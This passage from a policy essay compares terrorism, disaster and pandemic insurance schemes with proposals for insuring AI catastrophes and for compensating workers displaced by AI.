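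| Compulsory surcharges | 11.2 | 30.8 | 0 |

For the smallest of these attacks, the government in effect lends money that other businesses repay with a margin. It acts as an insurer only as losses grow, and in the last case taxpayers bear $40 billion unless the Treasury chooses to recover some of it. Policyholders bear losses above the cap themselves unless Congress steps in.

No US treasury secretary has ever certified an attack, so the federal terrorism insurance backstop has paid no claims. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, businesses waited for a decision on certification that was never made. Some had terrorism cover that applied only to certified attacks, and others had policies that excluded only certified attacks, so certification affected who got paid. A scheme to compensate workers displaced by AI could leave them waiting in the same way if it relied on an official to declare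 an emergency.

The market recovered and prices fell. According to the insurance broker Marsh, 27% of large American companies bought terrorism cover in 2003 and 59% in 2006, and the share has stayed near 60% since. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites reports in which the Congressional Research Service (2019) and the Treasury (2024) credit the programme with strengthening the private market. It is hard to say how much of the recovery the law caused, because insurers were also rebuilding their capital and no comparable attack followed. The law lapsed for twelve days in January 2015, but that was too short a time to show how the market would do without it.

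*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) examined share prices around thirteen steps in the law's passage. Prices mostly fell in the industries the law was supposed to help, such as construction, property and banking. One explanation the paper gives is that investors had expected the government to rescue uninsured companies after an attack and thought the law made this less likely. RAND researchers estimated in 2014 that, for attacks costing up to about $50 billion, the government would spend more without the programme than with it, because it would end up helping more uninsured victims. If that estimate is right, premise 5 is easier to satisfy than it looks, since the alternative to a public scheme is often an improvised rescue that costs more.

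Congress meant the federal terrorism insurance programme to last three years. It has extended it four times, and the current law runs to the end of 2027. Renewals have tended to shift more of the risk to insurers. The federal share of losses above the deductible was 90% at first, and the deductible was 7% of premiums in 2003. On 28 September 2026 the Senate passed another extension by unanimous consent (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had approved a version with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), and its bill would also have tightened the deadlines for certifying an attack (Recamara, June 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*).

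*7-Year Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the House passed the extension on 8 December and sent it to the president. The bill would extend the programme through 2034, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026). Congress acted with a year to spare, but policies sold during 2027 will run into 2028, so uncertainty about renewal affects cover well before the law expires. A scheme for workers displaced by AI would need a much longer horizon, because a young worker is exposed for decades.

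### Copying the schemes for AI accidents

AI developers now face some of the problems that reactor operators faced in the 1950s. In its S-1 filing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its current policies may not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

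Companies list every conceivable danger in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The evidence on existing cover is firmer. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given some customers uncapped indemnities. EconoFact notes that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

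Trout's answer is the compulsory indemnity described earlier, in which developers would pay the government a fee before each large training run. The government would deal with developers directly, without insurers, so that the fee could vary with each developer's risk, unlike the nuclear fee. A public agency would estimate the damage from each type of disaster, and a regular survey would be used to estimate the odds. The fee would depend heavily on the survey results. If the estimated chance of a $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 10,000 for a given run, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion.

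Developers know the most about their own systems, but they also want low fees. Trout would therefore use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents as a group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts choose "more than 1 in 1,000" but they had predicted on average that only 20% would, that answer earns a bonus. A respondent who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Trout adds that most respondents should be independent experts, and that the government could ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee. The method encourages honest answers, but if the experts are only guessing, the fee will be a guess too.

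The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets no public money. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to its competitors.

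*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers private insurers instead. Trout now works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. He would require a few leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes only, preferably from a single insurer that they own together, much as British insurers own Pool Re. This shared insurer would inspect its members, and they could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. He does not expect a shared insurer of this kind to appear without such a law.

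Investors could also carry part of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI disasters. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the developer pays

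2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the sum insured each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the total of $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The proposal expects the market to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulation and investor confidence help.

The cost of the bonds would vary with an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less. Choosing the trigger is harder. A court judgment would identify the responsible company but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some level, would release the money quickly, but the payout might not match the damage. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid disputes over which company was to blame, but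 it would spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. The bonds would also lose value just as AI shares fell, which makes them less attractive than hurricane bonds to investors who already own those shares.

All of these designs need estimates of losses that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues think the most useful part of the terrorism programme for AI is its method of producing such estimates. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how long the cloud outage lasts. They then estimate their losses and divide them among policyholders, insurers and the government. Participation has been compulsory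 since 2017, except for the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Estimated losses from one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion, more than twice the programme's annual cap.

The exercise measures how much a given disaster would cost, but setting a premium also requires its probability. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes may be much less predictable than bombs, and could spread around the world. An earlier theoretical paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), argues that the main obstacle is the difficulty of listing the possible disasters, and proposes generating scenarios systematically before quantifying them. CSIS would start from real events, with a national database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's system for reporting near misses.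 The two approaches complement each other, since records of small failures help estimate the frequency of disasters and imagined scenarios help estimate their size.

### Accidents and lost earnings

Under these proposals, as under ordinary liability insurance, a worker displaced by AI would receive nothing, because the insurance covers damage caused by something going wrong. That damage can include lost wages, as it did at Three Mile Island. If a faulty AI system shut down a payment network and a warehouse had to close for a month, the warehouse's workers might recover their pay from the developer or its insurer, but a translator who lost a month's pay because an AI system translates well could not.

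Terrorism schemes are a closer model for insuring against AI losses, because they pay whether or not anyone was negligent. But they still require an event with a date and a place, after which owners repair the damage and the claims stop. If AI displaced workers gradually, officials would have no such event to certify, and the lost pay might never return. Proposals to copy the American terrorism law for pandemics ran into a milder version of this problem.

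If AI cut US workers' pay and benefits by a quarter, they would lose $3.7 trillion a year. That is 37 times the terrorism programme's cap, and no levy on policyholders could recover that much. The Treasury would have to collect from the companies that had gained. Congress has already enacted a levy on reactor operators that is collected only after an accident, and a levy on these companies could take the same form.

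## Public flood and earthquake insurance

Public guarantees against terrorism and reactor accidents have cost governments little, mainly because large attacks and accidents have been rare. Floods and earthquakes are a harder test of premise 5. The United States, New Zealand and France have each run public insurance against natural disasters for more than forty years, and each has paid billions in claims. In California's earthquake scheme, by contrast, homeowners choose whether to buy cover and pay a price closer to their own risk.

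| Scheme | Who has to join | Price | Who pays when the scheme's money runs out | Homes with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US floods, 1968 | Owners in mapped flood zones with federally backed mortgages | Long too low for many homes, rising towards the full risk since 2021 | The Treasury, as a loan up to a limit | About 4% |
| New Zealand earthquakes, 1945 | Anyone who insures a home against fire | Same rate everywhere | The state, without limit | More than 90% |
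| French natural disasters, 1982 | Anyone who insures property | Same percentage surcharge everywhere | The state, without limit | 97% on the mainland |
| California earthquakes, 1996 | Nobody | Depends on location and building | Nobody | About 11% of its member insurers' policies |

### Floods in the United States

By the 1950s American insurers could not sell flood cover at a profit. They knew too little about the risk to price it, and many households could not have afforded a premium high enough to allow for catastrophes, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Flood Insurance* (2023). Congress set up the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, partly to reduce spending on disaster aid. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the programme and carries the risk, while private companies sell most of the policies for a fee. Residents can buy cover only if their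 town agrees to restrict building on land that is likely to flood.

Very few households bought flood insurance in the early years (Kousky, *Financing Flood Losses*, 2017). In 1973 Congress therefore made it compulsory for owners with federally regulated mortgages in zones where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%. Enforcement is patchy. In 2019, only 48% of households in those zones had a policy, compared with 2.2% outside them, where insurance is optional. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) put the share of all homes with a policy at 3.9%, even though FEMA charged less than the full-risk price for many policies.

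These figures count against the prediction in premise 2 that people would buy displacement cover if someone sold it. If most households value flood cover at less than its price, forcing them to buy it makes them worse off. But households may also go without cover because they expect disaster aid or do not know their risk. Floods killed more than 40 people in eastern Kentucky in 2022, and only 2.1% of properties in the affected area had federal cover, although about 47% face a severe or extreme risk. FEMA's maps had indicated to many owners there that they did not need it. Yet Phillis and Wildeman report in *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (2026) that the share with cover is about the same today, so bad information cannot be the whole explanation. Areas with high risk and little cover also tend to be poor.

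Congress had required the programme to offer discounts for many older homes, and its low premiums left it without a surplus for bad years. This did little visible harm until Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The programme's debt to the Treasury had never been much above $900 million, but in the fiscal year after Katrina it borrowed $16.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). After Hurricane Sandy, Congress raised the borrowing limit to $30.4 billion, and the programme reached it in September 2017 with claims from three more hurricanes still to pay. Congress then cancelled $16 billion of the debt. FEMA has borrowed again since and owes $22.5 billion.

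Policyholders formally owe this money and pay about $619 million a year in interest on it, or $136 per policy. GAO calculated that repaying the debt over thirty years would raise the average bill by 60% in the first year. It thinks FEMA is unlikely ever to repay the debt, so the loan has worked as an unbudgeted guarantee.

In October 2021 FEMA began to set each home's flood insurance premium according to its own risk. At the end of 2022 the median premium was $689, and it would have had to reach $1,288 to cover the full risk. The law limits most increases to 18% a year, so a premium that has to quadruple takes nine years to get there. GAO expects nearly all policies to reach their full price in 2037, with a shortfall of $27 billion before then. It also found that the discounts, which cost about $3.9 billion in 2023, go to many people who don't need help. Subsidizing only low- and moderate-income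 households would have cost between $0.6 billion and $2 billion.

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, compared areas where premiums were due to rise sharply with areas where they would barely change. By October 2024 the reform had cut new policies by 11% to 39% and existing ones by 5% to 13%, with larger falls where prices rose most. Poorer areas lost more policies than richer ones. Private insurers picked up some of these customers, gaining 75,000 policies in two years when the programme lost 224,000. Ortega and Petkov (2024), in *To Improve Is to Change?*, found that the reform also reduced the programme's revenue and increased its exposure to floods. The reform does not explain the whole decline, because policy numbers were already falling before 2021.

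Higher premiums also became a political issue. In 2016 two-thirds of policies were in five states, led by Florida, Texas and Louisiana, and members of Congress from those states have reason to resist increases. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader and a Louisiana Republican, attacked the new method for its "skyrocketing premiums" (The Advocate, *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*). Instead of agreeing on a lasting reform, Congress has passed 36 short extensions since 2017, the latest of which lasts until 12 December 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*). During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the programme could not sell or renew policies, and its borrowing limit fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion.

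There is still a good case for the programme. It settled nearly all of its Katrina claims, worth almost $16 billion, within a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), FEMA estimates that the building rules prevent almost $2.4 billion of flood damage a year. Peter Van Doren of the free-market Cato Institute argues in *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* (2022) that the programme "may be the best realistic policy option", because Congress will not refuse help to flood victims and so does better to collect premiums and restrict building beforehand.

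Private insurers also cannot replace the National Flood Insurance Program. In May 2026 a presidential review council proposed moving its policies to them. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) warns that private insurers would take the homes whose premiums exceed their risk and leave FEMA with the rest. A public scheme for displaced workers would face the same adverse selection if it charged everyone the same premium and let people in safe jobs opt out.

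### Earthquakes in New Zealand

New Zealand solved the problem of voluntary take-up by attaching public cover to private policies. Anyone who insures a home against fire automatically gets cover against earthquakes, landslips and volcanic eruptions from the Earthquake Commission (EQC), according to EQC's *Statement of Intent 2011–2014*. Private insurers collect the levy, which is the same rate everywhere, even near a fault. In 2010 EQC paid the first NZ$100,000 of damage to a house and the private insurer paid the rest. The levies built up a fund, and the Crown guarantee legally obliges the government to meet any shortfall.

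By 2010 the fund had grown to NZ$6.1 billion, according to RNZ (2017). A series of earthquakes then struck the Canterbury region, the worst of which killed 185 people in Christchurch in February 2011. Within months EQC's estimate of its claims had nearly doubled to NZ$7.1 billion, as Smellie reports in *Deficit blows out to $18bn as EQC kitty falls $1.1bn short*. Besides the fund, EQC had NZ$4.7 billion of reinsurance, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Public sector funding for the recovery in Canterbury*. Claims kept growing, and another large earthquake hit Kaikōura in 2016. In November 2018, with the fund empty, the government made its first payment under the guarantee, NZ$50 million. EQC told a public inquiry that the total later reached NZ$125 million.

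That is about 1% of what the fund and the reinsurers could contribute, so the fund provided most of the money. The guarantee mattered because it left homeowners with a solvent insurer after the fund ran out. According to Asia Insurance Review's *New Zealand* (2018), the government tripled the levy in 2012 and raised it again in 2017, but officials warned that rebuilding the fund to NZ$1.75 billion, the point at which reinsurance began to pay, might take about 30 years.

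After 65 years of levies, the fund was worth about 3% of one year's national output. In the 70/30 economy, displacement costs households 17.5% of the original output every year, so a fund of the same relative size would replace their losses for about two months.

EQC found it harder to handle claims than to pay for them. It had 22 staff when the first earthquake struck and soon faced more than 400,000 claims. It had previously settled most claims in cash, but now took on a large repair programme. By mid-2012 it expected to have paid NZ$4.1 billion and repaired 17,000 houses. In EQC's *Statement of Intent 2012–2015*, its chairman called this a performance to be proud of. But thousands of owners later complained of faulty repairs, and others waited years while EQC and private insurers argued over who owed what. By 2018 EQC accepted that it had made "mistakes and missteps".

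The reforms that followed made private insurers responsible for handling claims and raised the limit on public cover to NZ$300,000 a house. A new law that took effect in July 2024 renamed EQC the Natural Hazards Commission and gave claimants a code of rights. These changes kept the automatic cover and the guarantee, which are the strongest parts of the scheme. The scheme's weakness was its administration, and a displacement scheme that had to assess millions of workers one by one would risk the same failure.

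### Natural disasters in France

France also adds public cover to private policies. Since 1982 every property insurance contract has had to cover natural disasters that private insurers would not otherwise insure, mainly floods and drought. Policyholders pay for this through a surcharge, which is a fixed percentage of the premium regardless of location. Insurers can pass half of each claim, and everything above a threshold, to a state-owned reinsurer, the Caisse centrale de réassurance (CCR). If CCR's own losses exceed 90% of its reserves, the state pays the rest without limit. In return for this guarantee, CCR pays the state 10.8% of the premiums it receives.

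About 97% of mainland homes have cover under this design, although the law does not require owners of detached houses to insure them. The scheme has paid 3.6 million claims worth more than €50 billion and has called on the state's guarantee only once, for a few hundred million euros after the storms of 1999, according to *L'assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. CCR estimates that households in the French Antilles would pay ten times as much without the scheme.

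Payment under the French scheme depends on an official decision, as in the American terrorism programme, but French ministers regularly recognise disasters. They decide town by town, on the advice of a commission that tests whether the event was severe enough to occur at most once in ten years on average. A displacement scheme could use an official trigger in the same way if its test were based on a published statistic.

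Even so, costs have risen, mainly because clay soil cracks houses over months or years as it shrinks in droughts and swells in rain. The scheme has covered this damage since 1989 at an average cost of €700 million a year, but the average over the last five years has been €1.35 billion. From 2016 to 2024, claims were 119% of premiums, according to CCR's *Rapport au Ministre de l'Économie, des Finances et de la Souveraineté industrielle*. By the end of 2024, CCR's reserve for bad years was almost empty.

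In January 2025 the government raised the surcharge on most policies from 12% to 20%, which increased the average household's cost from €25 to about €40 a year. CCR then made a technical profit of €130 million after eight years of losses, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR): 2025 results* (2026). A minister can change the rate by order, so France made the increase in a day, whereas American law would spread it over about four years. Politics still delayed the increase, since the rate had stayed at 12% for 25 years while the reserve ran down. French legislators already doubt that 20% will be enough, and the Cour des comptes wants the rate adjusted regularly in line with claims. The flat price also gives people no reason to avoid risky land, so the scheme has to rely on deductibles and building rules.

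### Earthquakes in California

After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, many insurers restricted sales of home insurance in California because state law required them to offer earthquake cover with it. The state responded by creating the California Earthquake Authority (CEA), a public body that sells earthquake policies through private insurers. Its money comes from premiums, its member insurers and reinsurance. Homeowners can choose whether to buy a policy, and the price depends on the location and construction of the house. The state does not guarantee claims, so after a large enough earthquake policyholders might receive only part of what they are owed.

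Only 12.5% of California home policies came with earthquake cover from any insurer in 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*. In 2014 the figure was 10% to 11%, and in Napa it was 6% when an earthquake struck that August. Visits to the CEA's website that day were more than five times the usual number, as United Policyholders' *Insurance coverage likely to get more respect after the California earthquake* reports. This jump suggests that many people go without cover because they rarely think about the danger rather than because they have weighed it against the price.

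Price seems to affect demand for earthquake insurance less than one might expect. Between 2024 and 2025 the CEA's average premium rose by 10% to $965, and it lost about 3% of its policies. But its member insurers lost home insurance customers at the same rate, so the share of those customers with earthquake cover stayed at 11%. This is only one year of data, though, and sales rose in 2016 after the CEA cut its rates.

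In its favor, the California Earthquake Authority (CEA) owes taxpayers nothing and gives owners of dangerous buildings a reason to strengthen them. But it has never faced a major urban earthquake. When one comes, most owners will have no earthquake insurance, and the state and federal governments will have to decide whether to bail them out.

### Applying the record to lost pay

In New Zealand, public earthquake cover comes with every fire policy. Cover against losing work to AI could be attached to payroll in the same way, so that almost every employee would have it, including young workers who have never thought about displacement. The self-employed would need another route, perhaps through their tax returns, and graduates who never found a first job would be left out unless the law specifically included them.

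Pricing the cover by occupation would give people a reason to avoid jobs that AI is likely to take. It would also mean charging translators more each year as their prospects worsened, and the American experience suggests that legislators would soon cap the increases. A flat rate is easier to defend, but the cover would have to be compulsory to keep lower-risk workers such as nurses and electricians in the pool.

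No affordable levy would build a large enough fund. A 1% levy on US pay and benefits would take 25 years, before interest, to raise what workers would lose in one year if AI cut their pay by a quarter. The levy would also raise less when the scheme needed more, because AI would reduce the pay being taxed. Property schemes do not have this problem, since a flood in one region does not reduce premiums elsewhere.

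The terms of the guarantee therefore matter more than the size of the fund. The American flood programme borrows, and its policyholders are supposed to repay the loan. If AI insurance worked this way, workers who had lost a quarter of their pay would have to repay the money that replaced it. Under the French and New Zealand guarantees, the state covers losses beyond what the fund can pay, and it can tax people who were never in the pool, including the owners of AI.

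## Pandemic losses: insurance in advance against relief afterwards

Covid-19 cut incomes across whole economies within weeks, whereas a flood or an earthquake leaves most of a country's taxpayers unharmed. This makes the pandemic the closest precedent for a sudden wave of workers displaced by AI. Hardly anyone had insurance against it, and governments borrowed trillions of dollars to help people afterwards. If that relief worked well, a government could respond to displacement the same way and would have less reason to set up insurance beforehand.

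### Why business policies did not pay

Many firms believed they were insured against pandemic losses. Business interruption insurance replaces a firm's income when it has to close. About a third of small American businesses had it in 2020, often sold together with property insurance. But it normally pays only if something the policy covers, such as a fire, has caused physical damage. If a government orders the closure, the insurance usually pays only if the order results from such damage nearby. The Chicago Fed's *What Is Business Interruption Insurance* (2020) gives the example of bars and restaurants in Baltimore, which could claim for a 2015 curfew because it followed riots, a risk their policies covered.

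Most policies also excluded viruses by name. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, the Mandarin Oriental hotel in Hong Kong won $16 million from its insurer under a policy that covered pandemics. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for losses caused by viruses or bacteria. Insurers could easily afford one such claim, but a pandemic could force most of their customers to close at once.

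By November 2020 American policyholders had filed 210,454 claims related to Covid-19. Insurers had closed 84% of them without payment and paid $420 million in total, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021). Policyholders filed about 1,500 lawsuits. In the early rulings, insurers won dismissal in 90% of cases in federal courts and 51% in state courts. Results depended on the policy wording. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in January 2021 that many policies with infectious-disease clauses had to pay.

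Legislators in eleven American states and Puerto Rico proposed to make insurers cover the losses anyway. The insurers' trade association replied that closures were costing businesses with 100 or fewer employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month (InsuranceNewsNet, *American Property Casualty Insurance Association releases new business interruption analysis*). Insurers collected only about $6 billion a month in commercial property premiums, and all American home, car and business insurers together had about $800 billion of capital to meet every future claim. Covering the closure losses would have used up that capital in two to three months.

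That comparison overstated what insurers might have owed, because most small firms had no interruption cover. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation counted only the 30% to 40% that did and estimated that insurers would have owed them $77 billion to $172 billion a month, which would have used up the insurers' capital in five to ten months. The association's estimate also dates from the start of the pandemic, when closures were strictest. *U.S. insurers use lofty estimates to beat back coronavirus claims*, in Lincoln Daily News, reports that the association nevertheless used it to lobby successfully against the bills. Even the lower figures support the association's main point, since insurers had charged nothing for this risk and needed the capital for fires and storms. By mid-2021 no state had passed such a law.

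Separate pandemic policies did exist, but they were expensive and few people bought them. The best-known buyer was the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* suggests two reasons for the low demand that would also apply to displacement. Working out how much of a loss the insured event caused is costly, and buyers can reasonably expect the government to help them for free.

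### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank arranged pandemic cover in advance. Money had reached poor countries slowly during the 2014 Ebola crisis, so in July 2017 the Bank bought up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Investors provided $320 million of it through catastrophe bonds, and insurers provided the rest through swaps. Donor governments paid $107.2 million in premiums.

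For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions for a payout:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in developing countries.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- The number of cases in developing countries was growing exponentially.

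An independent firm reported in mid-April 2020 that the outbreak had met all the conditions for a payout. The insurance then paid $195.84 million, which was all $150 million of the riskier class of cover and a sixth of the $275 million in the other class, which paid a smaller share because it mainly covered influenza. On 27 April the facility's governing body divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The first payments went out in mid-May and the last by the end of September.

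Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in Gulf Times, said that the payouts would be "too expensive, too slow and too small" whatever happened. His first criticism is the weakest, since poor countries received 1.8 times what donors had paid in premiums. Speed is harder to judge, because the 12-week wait was long for a disease whose cases could double within days, but the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the cases reported worldwide when the insurance paid. The most serious problem was size, because $3 million does little for a national health system.

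The bonds' basis risk had already become apparent during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) notes that they paid nothing, mainly because nearly all the deaths were in one country. The money for that outbreak came from a separate cash fund, which could pay within days of a committee's approval. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020 and told the Financial Times that it had "no plans for a PEF 2.0" (PEF was the facility's initials), according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

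### Proposals for a public backstop

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020), a bill modelled on the federal terrorism insurance law. Insurers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to offer pandemic cover in all their business interruption policies, on much the same terms as for other events. Once the industry's losses passed $250 million, each insurer would pay a deductible of 5% of its premiums from the previous year. The government would pay 95% of the insurer's losses above that, until total losses for the year reached $750 billion.

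Under the bill, an insurer with $2 billion of premiums and $10 billion of pandemic claims would have paid a deductible of $100 million and 5% of the remaining $9.9 billion, about $595 million in all. Under the terrorism law it would pay about $2.3 billion. The bill had no surcharge on policyholders to repay the Treasury, so taxpayers would have borne up to about $710 billion a year.

Insurers' trade associations still opposed it, arguing that insurers could not diversify against a pandemic because it strikes everywhere at once. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thought that few insurers would join, because the limits applied to each calendar year and a pandemic could last for several. It added that the industry had too few adjusters to examine millions of claims at the same time. Making insurers join might not have helped, since they could have stopped selling interruption cover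 altogether, leaving firms uninsured against interruptions from fire as well. Unlike the associations, executives at the insurers Chubb and Farmers and the broker Marsh thought the risk was manageable.

The industry wanted the government to sell the cover itself, as it does for floods, and Chubb proposed a third plan. Maloney introduced a new version in November 2021. According to IA Magazine's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act Reintroduced in House*, the bill dropped the insurers' deductible and the $750 billion cap and covered up to 180 days of fixed costs and payroll. Congress passed neither version. By then it had spent heavily on relief, and the insurance industry had never united behind one design.

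European governments considered similar schemes. French insurers and the finance ministry worked on one for firms that the state ordered to close, but the ministry dropped the idea of a compulsory scheme in December 2020 because businesses did not want another charge during the crisis. A British industry group proposed a "Pandemic Re" modelled on Pool Re, the terrorism reinsurer, but the government did not adopt it. Few firms had thought about pandemic cover before 2020, and many could not afford it during the pandemic.

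### What American relief achieved

Congress set up most of its relief programmes in the CARES Act of 27 March 2020. It added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from April to July, and let many self-employed people claim for the first time. It chose a flat amount partly because many states' computer systems could not calculate one based on past pay. Where the state benefit replaced half of a worker's wage, anyone who had earned less than $1,200 a week received more in benefits than they had in wages. Most unemployed workers received more than they had earned.

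Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, studied the effects of the $600 supplement using anonymous JPMorgan Chase account records. Unemployed people usually spend less than they did at work, but while the supplement lasted they spent more than before the pandemic, even as employed people cut back. To measure the effect of the money, the researchers compared people who had all stopped receiving pay at the end of March but, because of a backlog at state agencies, began getting benefits at different times, some in early April and others only around the start of June. The households that got benefits promptly spent 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. Estimates based on later changes in the supplement were lower, down to 27 cents.

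The supplement had little effect on how quickly people found work. For the $600 payments, a 10% rise in benefits lengthened unemployment by about 0.6% to 1.1%. Earlier estimates were larger, and Ganong and colleagues attribute about half of the difference to the payments being temporary and jobs being scarce. Much of the rest came from conditions specific to the pandemic, such as employers recalling workers they had laid off.

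The other large programme, the Paycheck Protection Program, paid employers to keep their staff. Banks lent firms with fewer than 500 employees up to ten weeks' payroll, and the government repaid nearly all of the loans for firms that met loose conditions on wages and staff numbers. Firms only had to declare that the pandemic had substantially affected them. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* that employers with 94% of the eligible workforce took part.

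Autor and colleagues used ADP's payroll records to measure how many jobs the programme saved. They compared firms with 401 to 500 employees, which usually qualified, with firms of 501 to 600, which usually did not. Employment fell in parallel in both groups until the programme began. About a month later it was 4% higher in the smaller firms, but the gap had closed by September. Because this result might not apply to very small firms, they also compared firms with fewer than 50 employees that got loans early with those that got them later. Five weeks after approval, a loan had raised employment by about 12%.

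Together these results imply that the $510 billion lent in 2020 preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (one job for one year). Each job-year cost $169,000 to $258,000, while the average job saved paid about $58,200 including benefits. Only 23% to 34% of the money therefore went to workers who would otherwise have lost their pay. The rest went to firms' owners and to creditors such as landlords and suppliers.

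| Programme | Approximate cost | Share to the poorest fifth of households | Share to the richest fifth | Added to output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paycheck Protection Program | $800 billion | 3% | 72% | $0.36 |
| Expanded unemployment benefits | $680 billion | 32% | Just over 25% | $0.67 |
| Cheques to households | $800 billion | About the same as each of the next three fifths | Much less than the other fifths | $0.60 |

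The shares for the Paycheck Protection Program cover loans made in 2020, and the shares for unemployment benefits include ordinary state payments. The last column comes from the Congressional Budget Office. A later tax concession gave the richest fifth about $85 billion more.

Congress tried to target the loans better in 2021 by offering second loans only to firms that had lost revenue. Autor and colleagues found no effect of these second loans on employment, probably because the labour market was already recovering. They conclude that Congress was right to put speed before precision in 2020, since it had no system for identifying firms in trouble. Canada was able to limit its wage subsidy to firms whose revenue had fallen by at least 30%, because it already had the necessary administrative systems.

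### Whether cover has to come first

American relief gives some support to the view that a government can wait until a pandemic happens before arranging aid. The three programmes in the table cost about $2.3 trillion, while the business policies and pandemic bonds together paid about $0.6 billion by the end of 2020. Relief did not require anyone to define a pandemic in advance, pay premiums for decades or persuade investors to hold capital against one. It also came quickly and prevented the fall in spending that usually follows job loss. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which favours preparing for the next pandemic, recommends only a modest insurance programme that pays at once, with further relief on top.

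One argument for the opposite view is that much of the relief money went to the wrong people. Replacing the pay of the workers whose jobs the loans saved would have cost $115 billion to $175 billion, at most about a third of what the government lent in 2020. Business interruption insurance would also have paid owners, since it replaces lost profits, but only those who had bought a policy and suffered a loss.

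Relief also depended on politics. In July 2020 Democrats in Congress wanted to keep the $600 supplement and some Republicans proposed $400. They failed to agree, so the supplement fell to zero, and unemployed people immediately spent less. President Trump ordered a temporary replacement in August, but the money nearly always arrived after the six weeks it covered. A $300 supplement began only in January 2021, and several states ended it ahead of schedule that June. An insured worker would have kept receiving payments throughout these disputes.

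Cheap borrowing also helped. Ten-year US government bonds yielded less than 1% for most of 2020. Interest on $2.3 trillion is $23 billion a year at 1% and about $92 billion at 4%. A government already heavily in debt might also find investors less willing to lend.

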